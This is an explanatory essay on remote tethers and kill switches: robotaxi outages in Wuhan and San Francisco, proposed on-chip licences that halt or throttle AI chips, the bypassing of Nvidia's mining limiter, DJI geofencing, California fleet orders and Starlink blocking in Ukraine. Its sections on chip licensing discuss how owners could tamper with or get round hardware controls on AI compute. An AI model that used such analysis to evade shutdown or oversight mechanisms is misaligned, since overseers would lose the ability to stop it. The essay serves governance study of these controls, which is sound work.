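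Getting help quickly seems to have depended on luck. In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026), passenger Lu Guanggu said customer service didn't answer his repeated calls after his car stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. After about half an hour, a recorded message in the car cited a "network issue". He said the car left the main carriageway only after the in-car SOS system responded, and his 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. Another rider reached a person within seconds of pressing the SOS button, climbed out and walked away.

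Lu's account suggests that his car could still drive and was waiting for something, though it is uncertain what. Police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure", a term too broad to identify the cause. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, told Wang that a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's servers was more likely than a fault in the driving software, because so many cars stopped together. Analysts cited by TechNode suggested either a cloud communication problem or a flaw in the system's algorithms that triggered a "safe stop". Lost contact fits the timing and the recorded message, although the message was meant for passengers and may not describe the fault accurately. A bad update or a faulty piece of shared data could also stop a hundred cars at once while they were still connected.

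Some later accounts state the theory as fact. A commentary published 100 days after the event, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), gives lost contact with the cloud as the root cause without citing any official finding. On 2 April an official at Wuhan's transport bureau had said the city would publish the results of its investigation. In late July, The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reported that neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the cause. In September, when covering the service's return to the city, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that the company still had not published the cause or what it had changed.

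The government was much quicker to react than to explain. Citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, Bloomberg reported that China had stopped issuing new permits for autonomous cars (*China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, The Star, 2026). Companies could not add cars, start new trials or expand to another city, even if their own cars had kept running throughout the outage. The review ended in late June, and some cities gradually began issuing permits again. Apollo Go suspended its service in Wuhan and returned in August to parts of the outskirts, where some users could get a car and others waited a long time for one.

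If Zhu is right, the Wuhan fleet failed closed without a suitable safe state. The cars stopped, as the first half of premise 2 requires, but in places where stopping was dangerous. If he is wrong, the case has less to do with tethers, but it still shows what would happen if a centre stopped a hundred cars at once. A city deals with single breakdowns every day, but a hundred stationary cars block the roads that tow trucks and ambulances need and overwhelm the company's phone lines.

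### An overloaded centre in San Francisco

A different failure produced similar pictures three months earlier, on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights along major roads. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had about 1,000 cars in the city. Many stopped at junctions and stayed there. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that experts suspected a loss of mobile phone service, which would have cut the cars off from Waymo's remote staff.

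Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, gives another cause. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes a car asks a remote worker to confirm its choice before it moves. The worker sends advice but doesn't steer. With so many lights out, requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and the delays added to the congestion. The delays came from an overloaded centre rather than a cut link. Waymo could evidently still reach much of its fleet, because it later directed the cars to pull over and park, and then brought them back to its depots in waves.

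A centre can fall behind quickly even when it is only slightly short of staff. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 people can answer 40 requests a minute between them, but 50 arrive. The queue grows by ten a minute. After 20 minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and a new request takes five minutes to reach anyone, while the car may be stopped in the middle of a junction. The waiting cars block others, which creates more unusual situations and more requests.

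*On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, which the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith wrote within days of the events, gives three possible explanations for the jams. The cars might have had no signal. Remote staff might have reached them, but with advice that the cars' own software judged unacceptable. Or the company might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests when there were more than its staff could handle. He later added Waymo's account, which supports the third explanation but does not rule out that some cars also lost signal. The second explanation deserves more attention than it has had, because a car that can reject bad advice from the centre could also reject a good instruction.

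Smith also noticed that some of the stranded cars were blocking others, so someone had to work out which to move first. A system that handles each car separately is poorly suited to this. The same problem could arise if leases lapsed across a whole fleet. Once the servers returned, software could renew a thousand permissions in a few seconds, but it couldn't untangle the stopped cars.

Waymo's requests for confirmation worked rather like very short leases, each valid for one junction. The car stayed where it was until it received a message. To reduce this dependence, Waymo began sending its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, presumably with fewer requests for help.

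The link did prove useful to the city. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, heard that Waymo cars were blocking some emergency vehicles, telephoned the company's chief executive and asked for the cars to be off the road immediately. By his account, the company complied. A command is a good tool when the link works and someone answers the phone, though tow-truck operators still spent hours removing cars. At a hearing in March, the city's emergency management director, Mary Ellen Carroll, complained that police and other responders were becoming "default roadside assistance", as Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, reported. (California's rules on emergency geofencing address the related problem of keeping such cars out of an area.)

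### Pulling over without help

Engineers can respond to both episodes by building cars that pull over by themselves. A car's cameras and steering still work when it loses contact, so it can find a shoulder, a side street or the next exit, park there, and wait. Zhu told Wang that the Wuhan cars should ideally have done this, and Tech Brew's *the day the robotaxis froze* (2026) notes that driverless taxis are generally designed to pull over to a safe place.

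Engineers call the result a *minimal risk condition*, and the move that gets the car there a *minimal risk manoeuvre*. According to a post at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the model example was always a stop on the shoulder or somewhere else outside the traffic lanes, but the concept has since become badly confused. A company can now describe a dead stop in a fast lane as a minimal risk condition. Smith has pushed for four years to add a minimum standard to the definition in J3016, the document that sets out the industry's levels of automation. In his view, a car that pauses in an active lane to wait for remote help, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably belongs in Level 3, which relies on a person to take over, rather than Level 4, which doesn't.

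A mandatory Chinese safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 cars takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), it requires these systems to drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human, and specifies when and how they must carry out minimal risk manoeuvres. The version submitted for approval in June was more explicit about lost contact. According to 凤凰网's summary, when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, the car must handle the situation with its own local systems and may not leave the problem to remote staff.

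A car that has stopped safely still needs someone to retrieve it or get it moving again. *Automated Vehicles* (2026) examines scenarios for restarting a car after a minimal risk manoeuvre and concludes that remote and on-site human help both seem indispensable while the technology is spreading. If the car has stopped in its lane, a remote operator may have to decide whether it can safely move slowly to the hard shoulder. In Shanghai, staff must set out for an immobilised driverless test or demonstration vehicle within 15 minutes, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide. That is reasonable for one car, but an operator that lost contact with a hundred would need many staff on call.

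The reply works well for outages, and a fleet that could do this reliably would have avoided most of the trouble in Wuhan. But accepting it means giving up part of premise 2, because a car that can leave an elevated road by itself keeps driving on its own judgement after its permission ends, until it finds somewhere suitable to stop. At 50 km/h, a 30-second lease would otherwise limit travel to about 420 metres. If the next exit is two kilometres away, the limit becomes about 2.4 kilometres, which takes nearly three minutes to drive. The extra distance is a minor drawback when the cause is a failed server.

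The risk is larger when the car itself is the problem. If the centre withdraws permission because the driving software has begun to ignore pedestrians, that same software has to carry out the last manoeuvre. Engineers can reduce this risk by giving the job to a separate, simpler system that only brings the car to a safe stop. But that system needs working sensors and must be able to cross lanes of traffic, so it can't be very simple. The centre could also send a reason with a refusal, so that a car with dangerous software brakes where it is while a car with an expired contract drives to a car park. If someone blocked the message, though, the car would receive nothing and do whatever its designers chose for an ordinary outage.

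Premise 2 therefore holds only in a weaker form, which is that the machine reaches a safe state without help within a known time after permission ends. The centre can decide when this begins, but the machine's makers designed the process long before, and its success depends on equipment that the centre can't reach at that moment. The ability also has other uses, since a car that can drive two kilometres to a safe exit without the centre can probably drive two hundred. Once it can, only the lease check prevents its owner from using it that way.

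## Licences enforced inside AI chips

A lease check is only as secure as the component that runs it. If the check is software in a car's computer, the owner controls both the software and the computer. Several researchers have therefore proposed moving the check into the chips that AI runs on, which an owner can't rewrite and would struggle to replace. Under such an *operating licence*, the chip stops or slows down when its lease runs out.

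The proposals mostly concern the large processors in data centres, so they wouldn't shut down a delivery robot or a phone. They are more relevant to the biggest downloadable models, which still need data-centre chips to run at a useful speed, because a regulator might be able to switch those chips off.

### The first designs

Two American research organisations set out the idea in 2024. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND called it *offline licensing* because the chip can check a licence without being online. This suits data centres that keep their machines off the internet for security. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that someone could deliver licences to these data centres by hand.

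*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides any on-chip licensing scheme into three parts: a licence that states how much work the chip may do; a meter that counts that work, perhaps as arithmetic operations, energy or data moved to memory; and a throttling action that takes effect when the allowance runs out. In RAND's version, as Ansari (2026) describes it in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the chip drops to 1% of its normal performance. A job that used to take a day would take more than three months, but someone with 10,000 throttled chips would still have the computing power of 100 chips at full speed.

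The other proposal, *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called for a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless the chip's *firmware*, the basic software that starts and controls it, was valid and up to date. Where the rules required a licence, the chip would also need one that the manufacturer or a regulator renewed periodically. The immediate purpose was to enforce export controls, since a smuggled chip would be worth much less if it soon stopped working. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) supports periodic authorisation for much the same reason, but presents it as a way to reduce the number of working smuggled chips, not as perfect security.

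Neither organisation specified a circuit or program in detail. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out the simplest version he could, which a chipmaker might deliver to existing chips as a firmware update. Each licence is a small signed file containing a chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of *clock cycles*, the ticks of the chip's internal clock. The chip accepts the file only if the signature is valid, the identity number matches its own and the licence number is higher than any it has used. It then counts down the allowance as it works and halts at zero. Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which is about six days of continuous use at two billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of a current AI chip.

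This lease runs down with use, unlike the vehicle leases, which run down with time. A chip that is switched on but idle keeps its permission, and an owner could save up unused licences. A regulator who stops issuing licences can therefore limit how much more work the chips do, but can't be sure when they will stop. Petrie suggests requiring owners to show that they have used their old licences before they get new ones.

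### Ten thousand small locks

In the firmware version, one piece of software does all the checking, so a single flaw could unlock the whole chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie's September 2025 paper, proposes replacing it with thousands of tiny circuits called *security blocks*, spread across the chip. Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as adding numbers or directing data between parts of the chip. If a block has no current permission, it stops performing its function and the computation goes wrong. Someone who defeated one block would gain almost nothing, because the others would still be locked.

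Every block goes through the same cycle:

1. The block generates a random nonce. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks and sends them out, probably through the chip's owner.
2. The authoriser, which is the centre in this arrangement, decides whether to approve further use. If so, it signs a licence for each nonce.
3. The block checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer has built into the circuit. If the licence is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its *usage allowance*.
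4. Each operation that the block permits takes one off the allowance.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts the logic it controls.

The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on. Copying the public key from the chip wouldn't let anyone make a licence, because a public key can't sign one. Old licences can't be reused, because each one fits a single nonce. If a million chips, each with 10,000 blocks, renew twice a day for five years, the authoriser will sign about 36 trillion licences. With 128-bit nonces, the chance that a new nonce then matches any already used is about one in 10²⁵.

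The blocks need very little space. A compact circuit for checking signatures has about 9,000 logic gates, and at four transistors per gate that makes 36,000 transistors. Petrie allows about 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks then take up 400 million transistors, which is 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. The centre would have more to do than the chip. In the example above it would sign 20 billion licences a day, or about 230,000 a second. Ordinary computers can manage that, but the signing key, which the centre most needs to protect, would be in constant use. (Petrie would split control of the key among several parties. Who they should be is a political question.)

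The design is a *dead man's switch*, which stops a machine when a person stops doing something, like the pedal that a train driver has to keep pressed. Petrie chose it because a smuggled chip may well be in an unknown place, shielded from radio signals and disconnected from the internet, and there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to such a chip. The authoriser doesn't need to find the chip, because the smuggler has to come back for more licences.

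Petrie's design is mainly meant to stop a well-funded group, not a government, that secretly tries to unlock at least 10,000 chips with a budget of about $1 billion, or about $100,000 per chip for 10,000 chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses $30,000 as the price of an H100, so such a group would do better to buy chips without locks, as long as anyone would sell them. If the blocks did cost $100,000 per chip to defeat, they would largely meet premise 4, which concerns the price of removing a tether. Petrie treats a government that openly attacks chips in its possession as a harder, more ambitious case. He also requires that nobody can use the blocks to stop legitimate work or leak an owner's data.

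If a data centre loses its connection to the authoriser, Petrie's multi-day licences leave time to set up an emergency route, such as a satellite link or a courier with a storage device. This should work for an ordinary network failure. But if a storm also cuts the power, every chip's allowance returns to zero when it restarts, so the site would need the courier straight away, even if its licences had several days left.

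Secure sites may object to the traffic even in normal operation. Petrie estimates that the nonces take up about 10 kilobytes per chip. Random numbers look much like encrypted secrets, so a guard who inspects the outgoing file can't easily tell that it contains only nonces.

Licensing could also make training less reliable. A large training run uses thousands of chips in step, and one that stops may hold up the rest. If 10,000 chips each renewed their licences twice a day, and one renewal in 100,000 failed because of an ordinary fault, the run would be interrupted every five days on average. O'Gara and colleagues similarly worry that false alarms from tamper sensors may be rare on one chip but troublesome across thousands.

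### What exists in late 2026

Commercial chips already have many of the features that on-chip licensing would need. CNAS pointed out that iPhones use on-chip checks to keep out unauthorised apps, and that Google uses them to confirm that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Through Intel On Demand, Intel has sold server processors with some functions locked until the customer buys a licence, so a company can control part of what a chip does after selling it. Bypassing an AI licence could do more harm than bypassing Intel's lock, which loses Intel a fee, because the customer may be training a dangerous model. Such a customer may also put far more money and effort into the attempt.

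The H100 also checks that Nvidia has signed its firmware and can block a return to an older version. Petrie concluded from this that the chip probably had the main features his firmware design needed. He estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six, and that chips already sold could have the update within a year. Governments could encourage owners to install it by making it a condition of buying more chips.

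Chip licensing for AI is still a proposal, as it was in April 2024. Later that year, CNAS (2024) asked the US government to fund research on such mechanisms and to promise that new export restrictions wouldn't apply to chips that had them. In April 2026, Ansari classed hardware off-switches as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype. That September, Axios described the CNAS chip as a proposal that needed hardening. Nvidia announced a hardware "kill switch" called Sentry the same month, but for a different purpose. *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* (Lacsina, 2026) reports that Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds when it crosses a security boundary. A licence would act on the whole chip, including anything else running on it.

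The main technical obstacle is making the chips resist tampering. Companies designed most of these protections to keep thieves and hackers away from the owner's data, but under a licence the attacker may be the owner, who can keep the chip in a laboratory for months. In July 2025 Baker and colleagues judged that the relevant features of current and next-generation AI chips "appear unlikely to be robust". Individual researchers with small budgets had repeatedly defeated the hardware security of leading companies, and chipmakers seldom asked outside experts to attack their designs first. iPhones are a more encouraging example. Unlocking them was common in the early and middle 2010s, but the publicly known methods now work only on phones that have gone several years without an update. However, Apple made that progress over many generations of phone, and an update can't repair a flaw in an AI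 chip's circuitry. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million chips, about as many as Nvidia shipped to data centres in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each.

A separate device might avoid some of this. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, discuss a *guarantee processor* that sits beside the AI chip and produces evidence about what the chip has done or will do. A designer can keep such a processor simple and choose security over speed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought that one version could be ready in less than two years and then fitted to existing chips. Ansari objects that the processor would be a single point of failure, and that nobody has yet worked out how much it would slow the chip by standing between the chip and the outside world.

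New hardware also takes a long time to spread. Ansari estimates that the research would take 18 months to four years, and wide deployment another four years. Even if the leading firms had started at the end of 2026, wide deployment would come between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Meanwhile, O'Gara and colleagues warn, the number of chips without locks keeps growing.

Once new chips carry locks, the unlocked share of computing power could fall quickly. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has been doubling every ten months. If that continued after every new chip had a lock, the total would grow about 28-fold in four years, and the old chips would make up less than 4% of it. But most of the old chips would still work, so a group that had bought 10,000 of them in 2026 would still have most of its computing power, and could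 do more with it as training methods improved.

### Nvidia's mining limiter

Petrie expected his firmware to be simpler than a restriction that Nvidia had already tried. In February 2021, when graphics cards were scarce, Nvidia released the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limiter that roughly halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The company hoped to leave more cards for gamers. It said that a security check linking the card's chip, its firmware and the driver (the software through which a computer uses the card) would stop anyone from removing the limit.

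Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally disabled the mining limiter on some computers by releasing a developer driver that contained code meant for internal use. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people had already downloaded it. The company then sold revised cards and extended the limiter to other models. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full mining speed on most of these cards. In both cases, an owner needed only ordinary access to a home computer and a download. Ethereum ended mining that September, so the limiter no longer had a purpose.

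This is weak evidence against chip licences, because the limiter was a local restriction with no central control. The card itself had to detect whether a program was mining, and it didn't depend on permission that Nvidia could withhold. Petrie thought a licence would be easier to build because it doesn't have to distinguish between kinds of work. A licence also lets the central operator check which firmware a chip is running before each renewal.

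The accidental release is the more worrying part for a firmware licence, which also depends on the maker never signing a faulty version. The maker can fix the fault in the next release, but owners who benefit from the fault have little reason to install the fix. The sums at stake were also small, since miners wanted a faster return on consumer cards. A group that needs 10,000 data-centre chips can afford to try much harder to bypass a licence.

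### What a chip licence can stop

If the locks work, an authoriser can halt large computations on every licensed chip by refusing to issue more licences. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes using this ability for a worldwide "Compute Pause Button", which would stop companies and governments from training models above an agreed size. The paper acknowledges that the hardware parts of the proposal aren't ready. A licence applies to a chip regardless of which model the chip is running, but this hardly matters for a general pause, which is meant to stop them all.

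Petrie's blocks count operations but don't detect what the operations are for, which makes it hard to use them to contain one model. Suppose there are a million licensed chips around the world, and someone is running a dangerous downloaded model on a server with eight of them. If the authoriser knows which eight, it can refuse their next licences, though the owner still has the model file and can take it to another machine. If it doesn't know, it can only let the eight carry on or stop all million chips, including any used for weather forecasting or answering homework questions. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, it kept its other models running, but a chip licence couldn't have distinguished between them.

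A more detailed licence might help, and *Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes one that specifies a model, a budget of computation and a period of validity. The chip would then have to recognise the model it was running. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* leaves licences for particular weights to future work, and Baker and colleagues consider disguised weights difficult to identify. Even if that problem were solved, the hardware couldn't determine whether a model had done harm, so *Resourced Authority* leaves that decision to people.

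Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, propose slowing the chip instead of stopping it, because a full shutdown would also stop harmless work on the same chip. They simulated an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, and restricted parts of its memory system one at a time. Cutting one kind of fast memory to an eighth slowed a language model's processing of its prompt by up to 80% but barely affected the writing of the answer. Making that memory take eight times longer to respond mainly slowed the writing of the answer. The method can therefore target a type of work, but two models doing the same type of work would slow down alike. It also assumes that neither the AI nor a person can alter the hardware, an assumption Baker and colleagues doubt.

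Licences can't be enforced on older chips unless their owners accept new firmware or an extra device, and they may never be enforced on chips from countries that stay outside the scheme. In 2024, CNAS thought it helped that only a few allied countries made the most advanced chips, since only they would need to agree. But China's Huawei also makes AI chips, which would carry locks only if Beijing wanted them, and Beijing would presumably control the keys. A country that did join would want assurance that the factory had built the blocks as agreed and added nothing else. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) found that no single technique provides enough protection against such changes.

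Even when the lock on a licensed chip works, its effectiveness depends on what the authoriser knows about the chip. A licence identifies the chip but not its location. Petrie observes that a smuggler would have to keep submitting false applications, and that a regulator who found the chips missing at an inspection could stop licensing them. Until that inspection, the chips would keep working wherever the smuggler had taken them.

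## Limits on where a device may work

Premise 3 also requires the centre to know where a machine is. The usual way to act on that information is a *geofence*, a limit that software or a network enforces on where a device may work. People use the word for three arrangements that rely on quite different evidence.

With a *map check*, the device finds its own position, usually from navigation satellites, and compares it with a stored map of forbidden areas. The check needs no outside contact, but the centre has to trust the device's reading and the owner who holds the device. With a *fleet order*, an operator tells its machines to leave an area or stay out of it. The order has to reach each machine, and the operator mostly relies on the positions they report. With a *network limit*, a network denies service to devices in the wrong place. A device that needs the network then stops working, and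 its owner gains nothing by disconnecting it.

| Arrangement | When it needs contact | Evidence of place | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map check | Only to fetch new maps | The device's own reading | DJI's drones |
| Fleet order | When the order goes out | Positions that vehicles report | Driverless cars in California |
| Network limit | All the time | What the network knows about the device | Starlink in Ukraine |

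Only the network limit is a tether in the full sense. A fleet order, like a kill command, works only if it arrives. A map check doesn't involve a tether at all, because the device carries on without the centre. (The dispute over Polish trains that stopped at rival workshops also concerns a check of this kind.)

### Drones with a map on board

The largest trial of map checks involved small drones made by the Chinese company DJI. It introduced its geofencing system in 2013, when few countries had detailed rules for drones, and no regulator had ordered it to create or expand the system. According to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025), the company first drew zones around airports and added others in 2015 and 2016, after a drone crashed on the White House lawn.

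The strictest zones covered places such as airports, prisons and nuclear power plants. According to Hunterbrook Media's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*, a drone inside a zone couldn't take off, one that flew up to the border slowed down and hovered, and one that got inside while flying landed by itself. The pilot could only steer it sideways on the way down. The drones thus had a different response for each situation, which the Wuhan taxis seem to have lacked.

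A drone could enforce only the restrictions on the last map it had downloaded. Airports stay in the same place, but the authorities may close the airspace over a wildfire within hours, and a drone received the new closure only if it had an internet connection before the flight. On 9 January 2025 a small DJI drone hit a firefighting aircraft over the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles and damaged its wing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had closed that airspace to drones, and DJI's blocks were still in force in the United States. It is unclear why they didn't prevent this flight, but a map downloaded before the fire would not have included the closure. Some users also bypassed the blocks, according to SkySafe, a company that sells drone-tracking services.

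In the end DJI removed the blocks itself. DJI (2024) announced the change for the United Kingdom, Switzerland and eight EU countries in January 2024. It extended the change to the United States on 13 January 2025, four days after the collision in Los Angeles. Pilots who approach an old no-fly zone now see an alert in the app but can fly on. DJI (2025) said pilots would get the new maps by connecting the app to the internet and pressing "Update", so a drone whose owner never did this presumably kept its old restrictions.

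In a second post, DJI gave its reasons. Regulators hold the pilot responsible for a flight, and none had made geofencing compulsory, preferring measures such as Remote ID, which makes a drone broadcast the equivalent of a number plate. The blocks also hindered lawful flights. A pilot could get automatic permission from the FAA in moments and then have to wait while DJI's staff reviewed a separate request to unlock the drone, a delay that was especially awkward for rescue services. DJI's zones around airports followed an international template that didn't always match the FAA's maps. The company added that the system had always been "an educational - not an enforcement - tool", although it could land a drone against its pilot's wishes.

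Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, publicly disagreed. He wrote that there was "substantial evidence" over the years that automatic geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety, and that its removal would matter most for pilots who know little about restricted airspace. Engadget noted that pilots can switch off Remote ID on drones that weigh less than 250 grams, so these drones may now fly with neither automatic geofencing nor a signal that identifies them.

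DJI's complaint about double permission is fair, and a better link between its system and the FAA's might have resolved it. But the FAA told Hunterbrook Media that it doesn't require geofencing, so DJI was free to drop the blocks altogether. The decision mattered because DJI made more than 96% of the drones that sensors detected at 64 American sites, according to an FAA-funded study reported by DroneXL (2026), a specialist news site. Premise 4 is about owners who remove a restriction, but here the maker removed it for almost everyone with a single update.

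### Did the blocks keep drones out?

Nobody appears to have measured the effect of removing the blocks well. DJI cited "no evidence of increased risk" after the European change but gave no figures. The most detailed American study, ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), comes from a group of universities that does research for the FAA. The researchers collected Remote ID broadcasts near airports, mostly between November 2023 and November 2024, and finished before the American blocks were removed. They predicted more incursions around airports, prisons and other protected sites, but said the exact effect was unknown.

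Their data also show that the blocks had let many violations through. Around the airport at Terre Haute, Indiana, 26% of flights in the FAA's mapped area went above the height limit for their square of the map. One drone took off near a fast-food restaurant and flew over a federal prison and then a county jail. In the later study that DroneXL covered, which ran to November 2025, 58% of flights in mapped areas broke the height limit. DroneXL links this to the loss of geofencing, which "used to prevent exactly these kinds of incursions".

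The data don't support a claim that strong. The 58% has no comparable figure from before the change, and results vary widely from place to place. In the earlier study, 57% of the position reports at Terre Haute came from below the local limit, compared with 11% at Daytona Beach, Florida. A national average therefore depends heavily on where the sensors are. DJI's zones also didn't always match the FAA's map, so its system may not have been set to block some of the flights that broke the FAA's limits.

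Pilots' reports of drones near airports offer a longer series. The FAA received 327 in the first quarter of 2024 and 411 in the first quarter of 2025, according to The Debrief (2025). The blocks ended two weeks into that second period, so the rise of about a quarter looks damning. But Magill (2026), in *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter*, gives 320 for the first quarter of 2026, slightly fewer than before the change. The second quarter brought 601 reports in 2026, against 617 a year earlier. (The near-doubling in Magill's title compares spring with winter, and reports usually rise in warm weather.)

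If dropping the blocks had caused a large, lasting increase in dangerous flights, these figures would probably show some sign of it by now. They can't rule out a smaller increase, because a pilot on approach gets only a glimpse of something small, and investigators often find nothing afterwards. In June 2026 a crew landing at Newark reported a possible drone, and the FAA found no evidence of one. Three days later a pilot landing at Kennedy airport reported hitting a drone, but an inspection found no damage to the aircraft.

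An older study, reported by AVweb, suggests what DJI gave up. It compared drone flights with geofenced zones and found the zones "relatively ineffective" at deterring pilots unless they restricted what the drone could do. Zones that only produced a warning, or that a pilot could easily override, seemed to make little difference. A hard block probably does stop a careless pilot, who may not know the area is restricted, but it is a much weaker defence against someone who means to fly there and can tamper with the drone.

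### Two minutes to turn a fleet around

California uses fleet orders to keep driverless cars away from emergencies. During the power cut of December 2025, San Francisco's mayor had to telephone Waymo's chief executive, but the state now has a formal procedure. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out the rules, which the department adopted in April. The emergency duties have applied since 1 July 2026.

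When a local emergency official sends a company a message marking an area to avoid, the company must direct its fleet within two minutes to leave the area and stay out until the incident is over. Companies must also answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and give them a way to override a car and move it by hand. If a company's cars violate a restriction, the department can suspend its permit or limit its fleet size, speed or operating area.

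The two-minute deadline applies only to sending the company's instruction. A car at 50 km/h travels almost 1.7 km in that time, so one that is a kilometre from a burning building could reach it before the company has to send anything. The regulations set no similar deadline for the cars to leave the area, and how long that takes will depend on traffic, hoses across the road and how well the cars handle both. Still, an order to leave is more useful here than an order to stop, which would leave every car standing in the fire engines' way.

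An early version of the underlying law, California Legislature's *Autonomous vehicles* (2024), which legislators later revised, shows how much contact such a system needs. It required companies to monitor the status of every car on a public road continuously. The person who answered the emergency line had to know where all the cars were and be able to disable any of them. Officials could describe an area by a street address, a junction or coordinates, and could send the message by any commonly available means. This flexibility would help a fire captain send a message quickly, but the company would have to decide within two minutes whether the message was genuine.

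Fleet orders avoid many of the problems with DJI's map checks. The operator owns or manages the cars, so there is no hostile owner to block an order, and the order can cover an area that was restricted only minutes earlier. The company risks losing its permit if it doesn't comply, and police at the scene can see a car that shouldn't be there. Since 1 July, according to the law firm blog Inside Global Tech, police have also been able to issue a notice of noncompliance for an alleged traffic violation, which the company must answer within 72 hours.

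A fire or an earthquake can bring down the mobile network in the same streets that officials want to clear, and a car that has lost its connection won't receive the order to leave. If it is built to pull over and wait for help, as most engineers would want, it may park inside the restricted area. An operator could reduce this risk by sending the boundary to every car in the city at once, so that each can check its own map if the signal fails later, but this would help only the cars that were still connected when the order went out.

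### Starlink's approved list

Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, is a harder test because it was trying to exclude an army. Customers connect through a small dish called a terminal, which works only if the network accepts it. SpaceX can therefore cut off a terminal remotely, much as Anthropic could with Fable 5.

Russian forces had used Starlink in Ukraine without permission since at least 2024, on terminals that reached them through third countries. By late 2025 they were also putting terminals on attack drones, which let operators steer the drones in real time and made the drones hard to jam. According to The Insider's *No connection* (2026), a drone reportedly controlled this way hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region on 27 January 2026 and killed six people.

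Blocking terminals by location alone couldn't solve the problem. SpaceX could have switched off service in the whole area around the front, but The Washington Times (2026) called this impossible because Ukraine's army depends on Starlink too. The two sides' positions are often intermingled, so no line on a map separates their terminals. Ukraine and SpaceX therefore added other tests. By 31 January, terminals that moved faster than 90 km/h lost service, which cut off drones in flight. On 2 February Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a list of approved terminals. On 5 February SpaceX cut off terminals in Ukraine that weren't on the list, according to OSW (2026), a research centre in Warsaw.

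Both measures also affected legitimate users. A speed limit applies equally to an attack drone and an ambulance on a fast road. About 200,000 terminals were in use in Ukraine, and only around half had arrived through official channels, so many volunteers, businesses and soldiers had to prove that theirs were legitimate. UNN, a Ukrainian news agency, quoted Fedorov as saying that the list was at first updated once a day. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence told people whose terminals weren't working yet to allow up to 48 hours. A delay that inconveniences a shop could be fatal for a unit under attack, though the ministry had its soldiers register through their own battlefield system, and the first batch of approved terminals kept working without restrictions.

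The restrictions quickly affected Russian forces. Russian military bloggers complained that command posts had lost their video feeds and that control of the fighting had gone back to the level of 2022. Troops fell back on radios, field telephones and a Russian satellite service with bulky dishes. The clearest change was in the drones, which couldn't switch to substitutes like field telephones. Rubikon, a Russian drone unit that had regularly posted videos of strikes deep behind the front, published none in the weeks after the restrictions began.

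The effect on the war is much less certain. bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026) cites a source in Ukraine's General Staff who reported fewer attacks in some areas. The Insider reports 338 clashes on 1 February and no more than 200 on any day from 2 to 8 February. But the average for January and February was about 180 a day, so 1 February was unusually violent, and the number had already fallen three days before SpaceX enforced the list. Ukrainian forces then retook more than 200 square kilometres in under a week by one calculation, or 49 by a more cautious one. NATO officials credited the shutdown, although Ukraine had also moved large forces to that part of the front. On 10 February, OSW described Russian advances near Kostiantynivka and Kupiansk in the same period.

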